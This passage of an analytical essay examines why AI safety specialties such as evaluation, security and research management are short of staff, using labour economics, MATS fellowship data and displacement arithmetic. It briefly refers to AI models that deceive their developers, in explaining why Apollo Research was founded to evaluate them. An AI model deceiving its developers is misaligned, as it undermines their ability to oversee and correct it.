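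Williams also describes a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern, which gives good evidence that scientists trade pay for other rewards. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral jobs at leading universities and medical centres. He collected 164 job offers from 66 people who each had more than one, so he could compare offers to the same person. He counted a job as more scientific if it let researchers publish, encouraged them to publish, or let them continue their existing projects.

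The more scientific offers paid about 17 per cent less, which Williams rounds to 20. When Stern compared offers without allowing for differences between people, the discount disappeared, probably because the ablest scientists get both higher pay and more freedom. In his model, the salary is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

where γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is the basic value of that ability to the firm, and S is 1 for a science-oriented job and 0 for any other. Scientific freedom may make the scientist more productive (βₛ), and the scientist can bargain for a share of that gain (φ). But the scientist also values the freedom for its own sake (αₛ), so the firm can pay less. If freedom adds $50,000 to a scientist's output, the scientist can bargain for 40 per cent of it, and the scientist values the freedom at $55,000, the salary will be $35,000 lower.

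If AI safety researchers had the same preferences as the 66 biologists in Stern's study, an employer that forbade publication would have to pay about $240,000 to compete with a $200,000 job that allowed it. But the sample is small and comes from another field. Stern also couldn't rule out that the biologists wanted to publish mainly to get their next job. In that case, they would care less about publishing if future employers had another way to judge their work.

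Employers can also pay people to give up control over what they work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), whose model Williams summarises, use the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million at the start and $5 billion before the last stage. Saving on salaries matters more at the start, so early research suits universities, where scientists accept less money in return for freedom. Later research suits companies, which pay more and direct the work. A donor who funds independent AI safety researchers gets their labour fairly cheaply, but can't expect them to choose the tasks the field most lacks.

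Within AI safety, the evidence about preferences is mostly anecdotal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field rewards researchers more than other staff, including leaders. Founders take on more risk and responsibility than technical researchers, often without more pay or standing. Organisers of university AI safety groups are well placed to become field-builders, but most want to be researchers. According to Zurek, this is because they usually study computer science or something similar, and because technical jobs tend to pay better.

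### Who gets into the field

According to Zurek, fellowships strongly favour research skills, so someone suited to operations usually needs a personal connection to get a first job, or may retrain as a researcher to get into a fellowship. Zurek thinks people who want to start organisations face the same problem, because incubators and funders look for credibility that applicants usually gain through research.

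Selection of this kind can greatly change the mix of newcomers. For example, a fellowship might have 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom would be better at operations or management than at research. If it admits 10 per cent of the 700 researchers and 2 per cent of the others, it takes 70 researchers and six others. The share of people suited to operations or management falls from 30 per cent of applicants to about 8 per cent of fellows.

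People involved in recruitment think the field is losing useful people this way. Kidd, whose employer runs the largest research fellowship, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gain in field-building would come from targeting Amplifiers, the researchers who contribute mainly by managing others. Thirteen experienced professionals called entering AI safety their most complicated career change, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*. Zurek became a field-builder through a six-month track at the Astra Fellowship, which gave her a mentor and contacts. She can't imagine making the move from outside without something similar.

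However, employers don't have to recruit through fellowships. Labs can hire security engineers from the wider profession, and non-profits can hire accountants who know nothing about AI safety research. Employers also say they mostly lack experienced people, whom a few months' training would not produce. The bias towards research probably does the most harm in jobs that require good knowledge of AI safety but no research record, such as running a fellowship.

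### Learning from the available supervisors

Fellows usually work in their supervisor's specialty, so a specialty with few supervisors will train few newcomers. Zurek notes that some fellowships offer governance projects only occasionally, depending on their mentors. If every specialty trains people in proportion to its present size, a small one will stay small relative to the others, however badly the field needs it.

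In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 30 work in security. Each year, every specialty trains one newcomer for every five people it has, and nobody leaves. Each specialty therefore grows by 20 per cent a year and reaches about 6.2 times its original size after ten years (1.2¹⁰). The whole field grows by the same factor, so security's share stays at 3 per cent.

| | At the start | After ten years |
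|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 1,000 | 6,192 |
| Security staff | 30 (3%) | 186 (3%) |
| Security staff needed, if the need is 20% | 200 | 1,238 |
| Shortfall | 170 | 1,052 |

For security to reach 20 per cent of the field's staff in ten years by training alone, it would have to grow by 48 per cent a year while the other specialties continued to grow by 20 per cent. Each security specialist would have to train more than twice as many newcomers as a specialist in another area.

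Recruiting experienced people from outside would change this. If 50 people a year joined from the wider security profession and then trained newcomers at the usual rate, security specialists would make up almost 20 per cent of the field after ten years. Those 500 recruits would come from a profession of about five million, so the mechanism is more likely to limit specialties with no equivalent outside AI safety.

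Money can also help a specialty grow faster than the rest of the field. METR grew from 20 employees in March 2024 to just under 50 in October 2026, or roughly 40 per cent a year. That is about twice McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety as a whole. METR evidently did not have to wait for existing evaluators to train its staff at the field's usual pace.

Fellows can change specialty later, but research on other sciences suggests that this may lower their pay. Diethorn and Marschke (2022), in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, studied Americans with biomedical doctorates. Those whose jobs involved different tasks from their previous work had persistently lower pay. Postdoctoral training raised later salaries when the later job involved similar tasks, but was associated with lower salaries when the tasks were very different.

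American mathematicians faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in very different subjects. After 1992, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans in subjects the Soviets had specialised in each published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than expected in other subjects. By 2008 the loss added up to 2.2 papers per person, a third of what the average American mathematician published over the period. If these mathematicians could easily have moved to less crowded subjects, the loss would probably have been spread more evenly. Moving may be easier in AI safety, where many specialties use the same programming skills and models.

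There seem to be no published data on how many fellows stay in their mentor's specialty. A simple survey of fellows a few years after each fellowship would show how much the choice of mentor matters.

### Credit for published work

Machine-learning researchers build their reputations largely through papers, so they have less reason to do work that doesn't lead to one. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa developing AI for areas such as healthcare and farming. The interviewees said that building models brought prestige and jobs, while collecting and checking data was hard to track and earned little reward.

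Neglecting data had serious consequences. Ninety-two per cent of interviewees had seen a data problem cause further trouble later in a project, and 45 per cent had seen this at least twice in one project. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when new images had specks of dust on them. Some problems took two or three years to emerge. By then it may be hard to blame anyone for the mistake, and someone who had prevented it would probably have received no credit.

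Much of the work in AI safety earns little public recognition. When a security team prevents a theft, it usually has nothing to publish, and may not know that anyone was planning one. An evaluator can't easily build a reputation on a confidential report. Operations staff may save researchers months of work without appearing as authors on the papers.

However, the interviews don't show how much lack of credit mattered on its own. Sambasivan and colleagues also found that clients didn't want to pay for better data, that projects had tight deadlines, and that university courses used unrealistically clean examples. Among interviewees, 32 per cent described problems that conflicting rewards contributed to, while 55 per cent described problems involving messy or changing physical conditions and 43 per cent described problems involving a lack of subject expertise. Some of the conflicts over rewards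 involved outside partners who collected the data, so the 32 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people avoided data work to protect their careers.

Some philosophers argue that competition for credit is good for science because it spreads researchers across projects. Philip Kitcher made this argument in 1990, and Michael Strevens later developed it. Romero (2017) explains it in *Novelty vs. Replicability*. Suppose 90 scientists can choose between two ways of making a vaccine, one with an 80 per cent chance of success and the other with 40 per cent. If they all pick the better method, nobody tries the other, which might be the one that works.

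Now suppose that each successful team shares a fixed amount of credit, and that team size doesn't affect the chance of success. Each member's share shrinks as the team grows, so some scientists do better by moving to the less promising method. With 60 people on the first method and 30 on the second, each can expect the same credit (0.8/60 = 0.4/30), and nobody gains by switching. Similarly, an ambitious newcomer to AI safety might do better to write the tenth conference paper on AI control than the 658th on interpretability.

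Strevens adds that scientists give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats this rule as a way of distributing researchers for society's benefit. Because the credit goes to the winner, more people join the most promising project than if each project earned credit for its expected value. This distribution is efficient if a second team making the same discovery adds nothing.

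The claim that credit leads to the best division of labour depends heavily on how the model is set up. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes work by Ryan Muldoon and a colleague, who found that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions makes the models behave very differently. They concluded that the models don't support the claim.

Even if the models are right, competition can't attract people to work that earns no credit. Suppose the vaccine project also needs a guard to stop thieves from stealing the formula. The guard earns no credit no matter how crowded the two research teams become, so a scientist who cares about credit will never take the job. The same would be true of securing model weights if a lab rewarded its staff only for publications.

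Romero finds a similar problem with checking other scientists' results. Scientists get credit for a discovery when a journal publishes it, before anyone has repeated the experiment, and they get little credit for repeating someone else's. One project found that only about 39 per cent of published psychology results held up when researchers repeated the studies. Scientists at Amgen, a biotechnology company, could reproduce only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer papers, yet other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that held up.

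Evaluators who check a developer's safety claims do similar work, but METR's fame shows that they can earn a lot of recognition, at least when they publish much of their research. An evaluator who repeats standard tests and reports privately to a lab may get much less.

Lack of academic credit matters less if employers reward people in other ways. A lab can promote a security engineer who has never written a paper and pay them as much as a researcher. Security professionals also have their own conferences and can earn their peers' respect by finding serious flaws. Credit for papers is more likely to influence doctoral students, fellows and independent researchers, who may need publications to get a job.

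### Demand, rare skills, hiring standards and pay

A prestigious specialty with good training can still be short of people, because demand may grow faster than anyone can train staff. A specialty of 100 people that grows by 20 per cent a year will take almost four years to reach 200. An employer that suddenly wants all 200 will have empty posts until then, unless it can recruit from elsewhere.

The organisations that train people for AI safety also need more staff. In August 2026 MATS advertised for someone to help it double its team and fill more than 40 posts a year (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026). MATS found in 2024 that small organisations usually start to need managers as they grow, so several growing at once may all be looking for managers.

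A shortage caused by a jump in demand should shrink once growth slows and more people finish training. Warnings about a shortage of security staff go back to 2019, so a single jump can't explain them. Demand could have kept rising faster than supply, but something else may also be keeping people out of the field.

The number of applicants helps distinguish some of the other explanations for a shortage. Few people will apply if they are avoiding the specialty, but many may apply and few get jobs if employers need a rare combination of skills or set very high standards. AI-written applications make this test less reliable.

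It is harder to tell whether employers can't fill a job because the skills are rare or because their standards are too high. An employer could test this by hiring some candidates just below its usual standard and comparing their work with that of its other recruits, but no AI safety employer seems to have published such a comparison. Zurek points out that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that fellowship staff with thousands of applications have little time for each. Some employers that can't find suitable candidates may therefore have rejected people who could do the job.

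Pay is in principle an easier explanation to test, since an employer can raise its offer and see who applies. METR's high salaries don't show whether pay is a cause of the shortages, because the shares that labs offer may be worth more.

### Which explanation fits each case

| Specialty | Explanation with most support | Explanation with little support |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Demand jumped, and few people meet METR's standard | Low standing |
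| Security | Security and AI safety people rarely meet, and few can defend against states | Low pay outside government |
| Senior research | Experience takes years, and employers avoid training newcomers | Lack of credit |
| Research management | People prefer to do research | A general lack of managers |
| Operations | Employers want rare combinations of skills and hire cautiously | Too few applicants |
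| Grantmaking | Budgets grew quickly, and standards are high | Too few applicants |
| Policy | Location and citizenship rules narrow the choice | Too little evidence to say |

The timing of the shortage in evaluation suggests that rising demand caused it. Barnes said that METR couldn't find enough people in the same summer that its funding rose sharply, and soon afterwards the labs promised to admit outside evaluators. METR's high standards and competition from labs probably made the shortage worse.

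Several explanations fit the shortage in security because the field includes different kinds of work. Few people have defended a company against a major intelligence service, so labs would struggle to hire them even if everyone in the profession admired the work. Outside the labs, the lack of contact between the security and AI safety communities probably matters more. A shortage of supervisors could hold back newer areas such as AI control and verification, where an ordinary security career doesn't teach all the necessary skills.

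Research is the work that earns the most credit, so a lack of credit can't explain the shortage of senior researchers. The field's success in attracting beginners may have made the shortage worse. McAleese estimates that technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, which means that at least half of those working in 2025 had joined within the previous three years. Employers add to the problem when they refuse to hire anyone who needs supervision.

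The shortage of research managers is the one most likely to result from people's career choices. Employers say that people drawn to AI safety would rather do research themselves, while the wider economy has plenty of managers. If the Roy model is right, employers should have to pay research managers more than researchers with similar options elsewhere. Comparing the pay offered and the number of applicants for the two jobs would help test this.

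Operations and grantmaking, by contrast, can attract many applicants. One special-projects post drew 670 applications, and Coefficient's hiring round drew more than 1,500. A general dislike of the work is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although the best candidates might still prefer other jobs. Operations employers often want people with both experience and a deep knowledge of AI safety. In grantmaking, Coefficient planned to give away two and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025. It can evidently hire quickly in some areas, since Zurek reports that its technical AI safety team tripled in about a year. Its remaining vacancies are probably largely due to its hiring standards and the limited time its managers have to train people.

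Citizenship and location rules shrink the pool of candidates for some policy jobs. But without figures for applicants and unfilled jobs, we cannot tell whether these rules matter more than employers' standards, or how many policy jobs are hard to fill.

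## Training, pay and other remedies

The usual remedy for staff shortages in AI safety is a fellowship that trains newcomers and introduces them to employers. Organisations have also set up courses for particular specialties, paid for work on chosen subjects and proposed better ways of hiring. Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety, but no major programme has shown how many would have entered the field anyway. Some remedies also fill a post by moving someone from another employer, which leaves a vacancy there.

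### How MATS works

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a project of about three months. It offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and a research manager's help. Fellows can then apply for an extension with six months' funding, and MATS reports that about 80 per cent of recent applicants have received one. In an appeal for donations, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

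MATS has grown quickly. It had 63 scholars and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that season. The number of applicants has grown faster than the number of places. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site that may contain errors, lists 461 applicants for 60 places in summer 2023. Three years later, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers. About 26 per cent of those applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so adding up the applicants from each round would count many people more than once.

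MATS breaks down the summer 2026 round by research track:

| Track | Applicants who chose it | Offers to those applicants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap. Of the people who received offers, 85 per cent had chosen empirical research. MATS offered a wider range in its autumn 2026 programme, with seven tracks, including one in systems security and new ones in biosecurity and in founding and field-building.

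The scoring system may favour people who already do similar research. In the empirical track, an AI system scored each applicant's research skills (R), technical skills (T) and soft skills (S), and MATS combined the scores as

0.50mR + 0.35T + 0.15S

where m is 1 if the applicant's experience closely matches the projects they want to join, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area, and 0.60 if it is further away. About 600 people with the highest totals went on to apply to particular mentors.

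Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that a student in the field gets 8 for research, 6 for technical skills and 6 for soft skills, for a total of 7.0. An engineer from another field gets 8, 9 and 8, but the engineer's research counts as distant, which lowers the total to 6.75. The engineer ranks below the student despite scoring at least as high in every category. An engineer who applied to a project close to their old work would not lose these points, so the effect depends partly on which projects MATS offers.

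### What the 80 per cent figure leaves open

MATS says that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. Its 2024 survey gave a similar result. Of the 72 people who responded, who made up 46 per cent of the alumni of its first four programmes, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers don't fill employers' vacancies, though their work may be valuable.

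The people who replied may also have been more successful than those who didn't. The true share working in AI safety could have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did.

Other fellowships seem to have similar results. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of 647 alumni of nine fellowships were still in the field, although his judgements about who counted were quick and subjective. He also found that 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship, so finishing one doesn't always lead to a job.

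Even a precise figure would not show how many people entered AI safety because of MATS. Some participants would probably have done the same work anyway, as with the schemes that pay doctors to work in short-staffed areas. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, argues that people this committed are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. She quotes a similar warning from Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which was commissioned by the camp, a research programme for newcomers.

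Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave its full cost per outcome. After she published her audit, ML4Good, which was not among the 17, released an assessment that included a response rate and costs. It said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

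The closest thing to an estimate of MATS's counterfactual effect covers publications, and there is no comparable estimate for careers. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. The 78 per cent includes people who answered only "possibly", and the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Someone who would have published nothing that year without MATS might still have found a job in AI safety.

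A later survey suggests that MATS helps people partly by making them easier to hire. Of 123 alumni who replied in late 2025, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS treats these results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. A better CV may help a fellow win a post that another good candidate would have taken. It can also save an employer time, which is valuable but does not add a worker.

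Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. At Kidd's figure, 100 additional fellows cost $4.08 million. If 80 of them go on to work in AI safety, the cost is $51,000 per person. If 50 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional person rises to $136,000. If employers could also have filled 20 of the other 30 posts just as well, it rises to $408,000. The 50 and the 20 are hypothetical, but the published results can't rule them out.

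Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible. Many of them may have entered eventually, but he thinks the field has only a few years to make a difference. He also said Coefficient Giving had made several detailed internal studies of MATS, none of them public. He doubted that outside analysts who knew little about AI safety would do better, though he supported the idea of a capable independent evaluator.

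Programmes could get better evidence of their effect by tracking applicants who nearly got in. In summer 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. If the waitlisted people were almost as promising, comparing the two groups' later careers would give a rough estimate of what the programme achieved. One cohort would probably be enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but a 10-point difference could easily go undetected, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

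The comparison would be reasonable only if small differences in ranking mean little. MATS (2026) found some support for this when it studied how it selects fellows. In three cohorts, application information explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well mentors would rate them. This may be partly because most people who got in had good scores, which makes it hard to see whether low scorers would have done worse.

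Someone from ML4Good objected that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its best three members, and the comparison would miss them because none is a borderline case. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make a bigger difference to borderline ones. Neither had data to settle this. A lottery among strong applicants would provide better evidence, but Kidd said it could waste the time of MATS's best mentors, who are volunteers and choose their own fellows. Comparing fellows with people on the waiting list would not change how fellows are chosen.

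People often decide to enter the field before they apply for a fellowship. In 2023 Coefficient surveyed 329 people who were working, or likely to work, on AI and other catastrophic risks, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 2 per cent named MATS. The sample was not representative, and MATS was still new in the years the survey mostly covered. But if university groups have this much influence, they help explain why so many newcomers are students, who can't fill posts for experienced staff.

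### Training for particular specialties

Security courses are most useful for engineers who already know how to defend computer systems. 80,000 Hours recommends a week-long AI Security bootcamp and a research fellowship for professionals run by Heron, which also gives careers advice. 80,000 Hours suggests the ERA Fellowship for people who want to study one security problem in more depth. An experienced engineer may need only a week to learn how AI systems differ from other software, but a graduate can't learn to defend a lab against a foreign intelligence service in that time. Courses that recruit from the wider security profession could therefore add experienced people to AI safety fairly quickly.

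Much of the training in evaluation takes place within general fellowships. MATS's mentors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a fellow can learn from people who may later want to hire them. In winter 2023–24, however, MATS noticed that its scholars liked the idea of working for an evaluation organisation or a government institute, but preferred to continue their own research. A reader of MATS's retrospective replied that scholars' interests depended on how MATS chose them. The reader suggested that MATS could give priority to people with other interests, which would take little effort to try.

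For policy, the placements that MATS's interviewees favoured could be in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, where fellows would also meet possible employers. A temporary placement reduces a shortage only if the fellow takes a policy job afterwards. Talos, a fellowship that focuses on such jobs, claims that 58 of its 83 alumni (70 per cent) got one. Thomas-Walters found this figure only in an appeal for donations, and Talos had published no impact report. Her audit also covered the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in American government, and found no comparison group for it.

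Field-builders have had very few training places. The Astra Fellowship's field-building track had two fellows in the first half of 2026 and has since been replaced by the Generator Residency, run by the non-profits Constellation and Kairos. The residency and MATS's new track are both too recent to show whether participants will stay in field-building. Kairos had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and has since raised $50 million. Thomas-Walters notes that it did so with the help of a self-described "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people.

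Experienced people may need contacts and knowledge of the field more than a long course. Successif, High Impact Professionals, Probably Good and Consultants For Impact offer them careers advice and events. Zurek thinks the field also needs ways to reach large numbers of professionals, give them relevant experience and introduce them to employers. An adviser at Successif wrote that clients often ask how well fellowships help people change careers, which is hard to answer while the programmes publish so little. Kidd's appeal for donations included a plan for a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. The residency would target the shortage of supervisors more directly than training another class of beginners, provided the residents didn't leave supervisory jobs to take part.

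Headhunting gives more direct evidence of whether a service helped. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. Thomas-Walters found no other organisation that came close to asking what the employer would have done without the service. Even in these 15 cases, the employer might otherwise have hired someone else who was just as good.

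### Grants for chosen subjects

Funders can influence which work people do by naming the subjects they want to support. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did this in 2025 with a call for proposals in technical AI safety. 80,000 Hours recommends Coefficient's broader call, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, to people who want to run security workshops. Coefficient also funds career changes. Funding is therefore available for security training as well as research, if someone is willing to organise the training.

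A call for proposals may change what researchers do or only how they describe it. For example, a researcher who studies how a model stores facts may present the same project as a way to detect deception if a funder asks for work on deception. The funder would then list more grants for work on deception, but no more people would be studying it. To tell which had happened, the funder would need to compare each researcher's work before and after the grant, and ideally also compare grantees with similar applicants it turned down. Coefficient said in a review of another call, for projects that help people choose effective careers, that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

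Grants to individuals can make it easier to leave a secure career. Marius Hobbhahn, a German doctoral student, began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He said the grant removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible. He then paused his doctorate to join MATS, concluded that nobody was building evaluations for models that deceive their developers, and founded Apollo Research. He credits MATS with giving him time to develop the idea and find his first staff, and says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it.

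Apollo is the best example of a general fellowship helping a specialty that is now short of people. But one success doesn't show how often fellowships produce new evaluation organisations, and the Coefficient grantmaker who collected Hobbhahn's account admits choosing people who had done well. A new organisation also needs staff, and if Apollo had hired all of its staff from other evaluation organisations, the number of people working on evaluations would not have grown.

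One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insurance for people who leave good jobs to start field-building projects. A funder would pay founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. The maximum payout would be $300,000 per person, but the reader expected most founders to find work within a few months. Three months at the highest rate would cost $15,000. The scheme could attract people who couldn't otherwise afford the risk, though it might also attract some with weak projects.

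### Changes to hiring

Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could test four to five times as many people as the usual fellowship, though candidates would get less research done. Employers could see whether newcomers can do the work and rely less on references from colleagues. But some interviewees found even three-month fellowships too short to judge whether someone can work independently. A month away from home is also hard for an experienced professional with a job and a family, so these trials might favour students and people out of work.

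Employers also wanted a standard assessment form for every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence, and filled in by a mentor whose judgement they know. MATS's data suggest that such a form could be less informative than it looks, because mentors who think highly of a fellow tend to give high marks for everything. When mentors rated fellows on four qualities, a single general impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. An employer might learn more from a description of what the fellow did without help.

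Early ratings can also be badly wrong about individuals. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's retrospective assessment of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On average, the senior researcher's view of their promise had barely changed, but some individual ratings had risen or fallen a lot. The senior researcher had originally rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". Employers who treat a fellowship assessment as final could miss people like them.

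Referring rejected applicants to other programmes is probably the cheapest of these reforms. Zurek suggests that programmes tell people when they narrowly missed a place, send them a list of similar programmes, and let the strongest go straight to an interview elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collects examples of rejection letters and provides two templates. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database that would let organisations share information about applicants who consent.

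Some fellowships have empty places and could immediately consider people from MATS's waiting list. This would mostly help with research. Programmes would do more for the other specialties with shortages if they also told suitable applicants about jobs in operations, security and research management. With a shared database of applicants, one programme's mistaken low score could hurt an applicant's chances with every other employer. Sharing only positive recommendations would reduce that risk.

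### Pay and displacement

A pay rise can fill a post without adding anyone to the field. Suppose two institutes each have money for ten evaluators and pay each one $200,000 a year. The first has ten and the second has nine. If the second raises everyone's salary to $230,000 and an evaluator moves there from the first, the first now has the empty post, and the two institutes still employ nineteen evaluators between them.

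If the first institute matches the new salary to keep its remaining staff, the two together will pay $570,000 a year more than before and still have 19 evaluators and one vacancy. The second institute may reasonably call its pay rise a success, but a donor who funds both will be paying more for the same staff, an effect called displacement.

The result depends on where the new evaluator comes from:

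| Previous job | Evaluators at the two institutes | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The other institute | 19 | The vacancy moves |
| Interpretability, with a suitable applicant ready to take over | 20 | The interpretability team stays full |
| An ordinary software company | 20 | AI safety gains a worker |
| A lab's evaluation team | 20 | The lab has one evaluator fewer |

Higher pay may do more good over several years than this example suggests. It may persuade engineers outside AI safety to retrain, and evaluators to stay in the field. METR's salaries could have both effects, even if many of its recruits come from other safety organisations. But stipends may already be high enough for many newcomers. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour in winter 2023–24 after alumni said they would have accepted less. This is weak evidence about experienced people, who have more to give up.

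Pay supplements for government evaluators would have similar limits. A supplement could help a public institute keep someone a lab is trying to hire, which the government may have good reasons to want. It would add an evaluator to the field only if that person came from other work or would otherwise have left it. Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation, can also shift a shortage from one employer to another. The six METR researchers at Anthropic gain access they could not get from outside, but METR has six fewer people for its other projects. By contrast, Anthropic drew on staff from outside AI safety when it moved product engineers to security.

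Even founding a training organisation can take people from specialties that are short of them. The Coefficient grantmaker argues that many recent recruits at METR, Apollo and similar organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring others into the field. If an evaluator leaves METR to do this, the shortage there immediately gets worse. The move increases the number of evaluators only if the new group eventually brings in more than one person who can do the same work, which could take years if it recruits students.

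Each remedy can therefore add people to a short specialty or only move them:

| Remedy | Adds people if | Only moves them if |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship | Fellows would not otherwise have entered the specialty | They would have found similar jobs anyway |
| Security course | Engineers come from ordinary security jobs | They already protect AI systems elsewhere |
| Mid-career advice or headhunting | The employer would have found nobody as good | Another short employer loses the person |
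| Grant call | Researchers change subject or come from outside | Grantees leave another short specialty |
| Sharing rejected candidates | They take places that would have stayed empty | They replace equally good candidates |
| Pay rise | Recruits come from outside, or staff would have left the field | Recruits come from similar employers |

On present evidence, courses and headhunting aimed at experienced people outside AI safety seem most likely to ease its staff shortages, because they draw on much larger professions. Another general research fellowship seems less promising, unless it selects people for the specialties that are short of staff. Employers could easily test these judgements by recording each recruit's previous job and asking the hiring manager what would have happened if that person had not applied.
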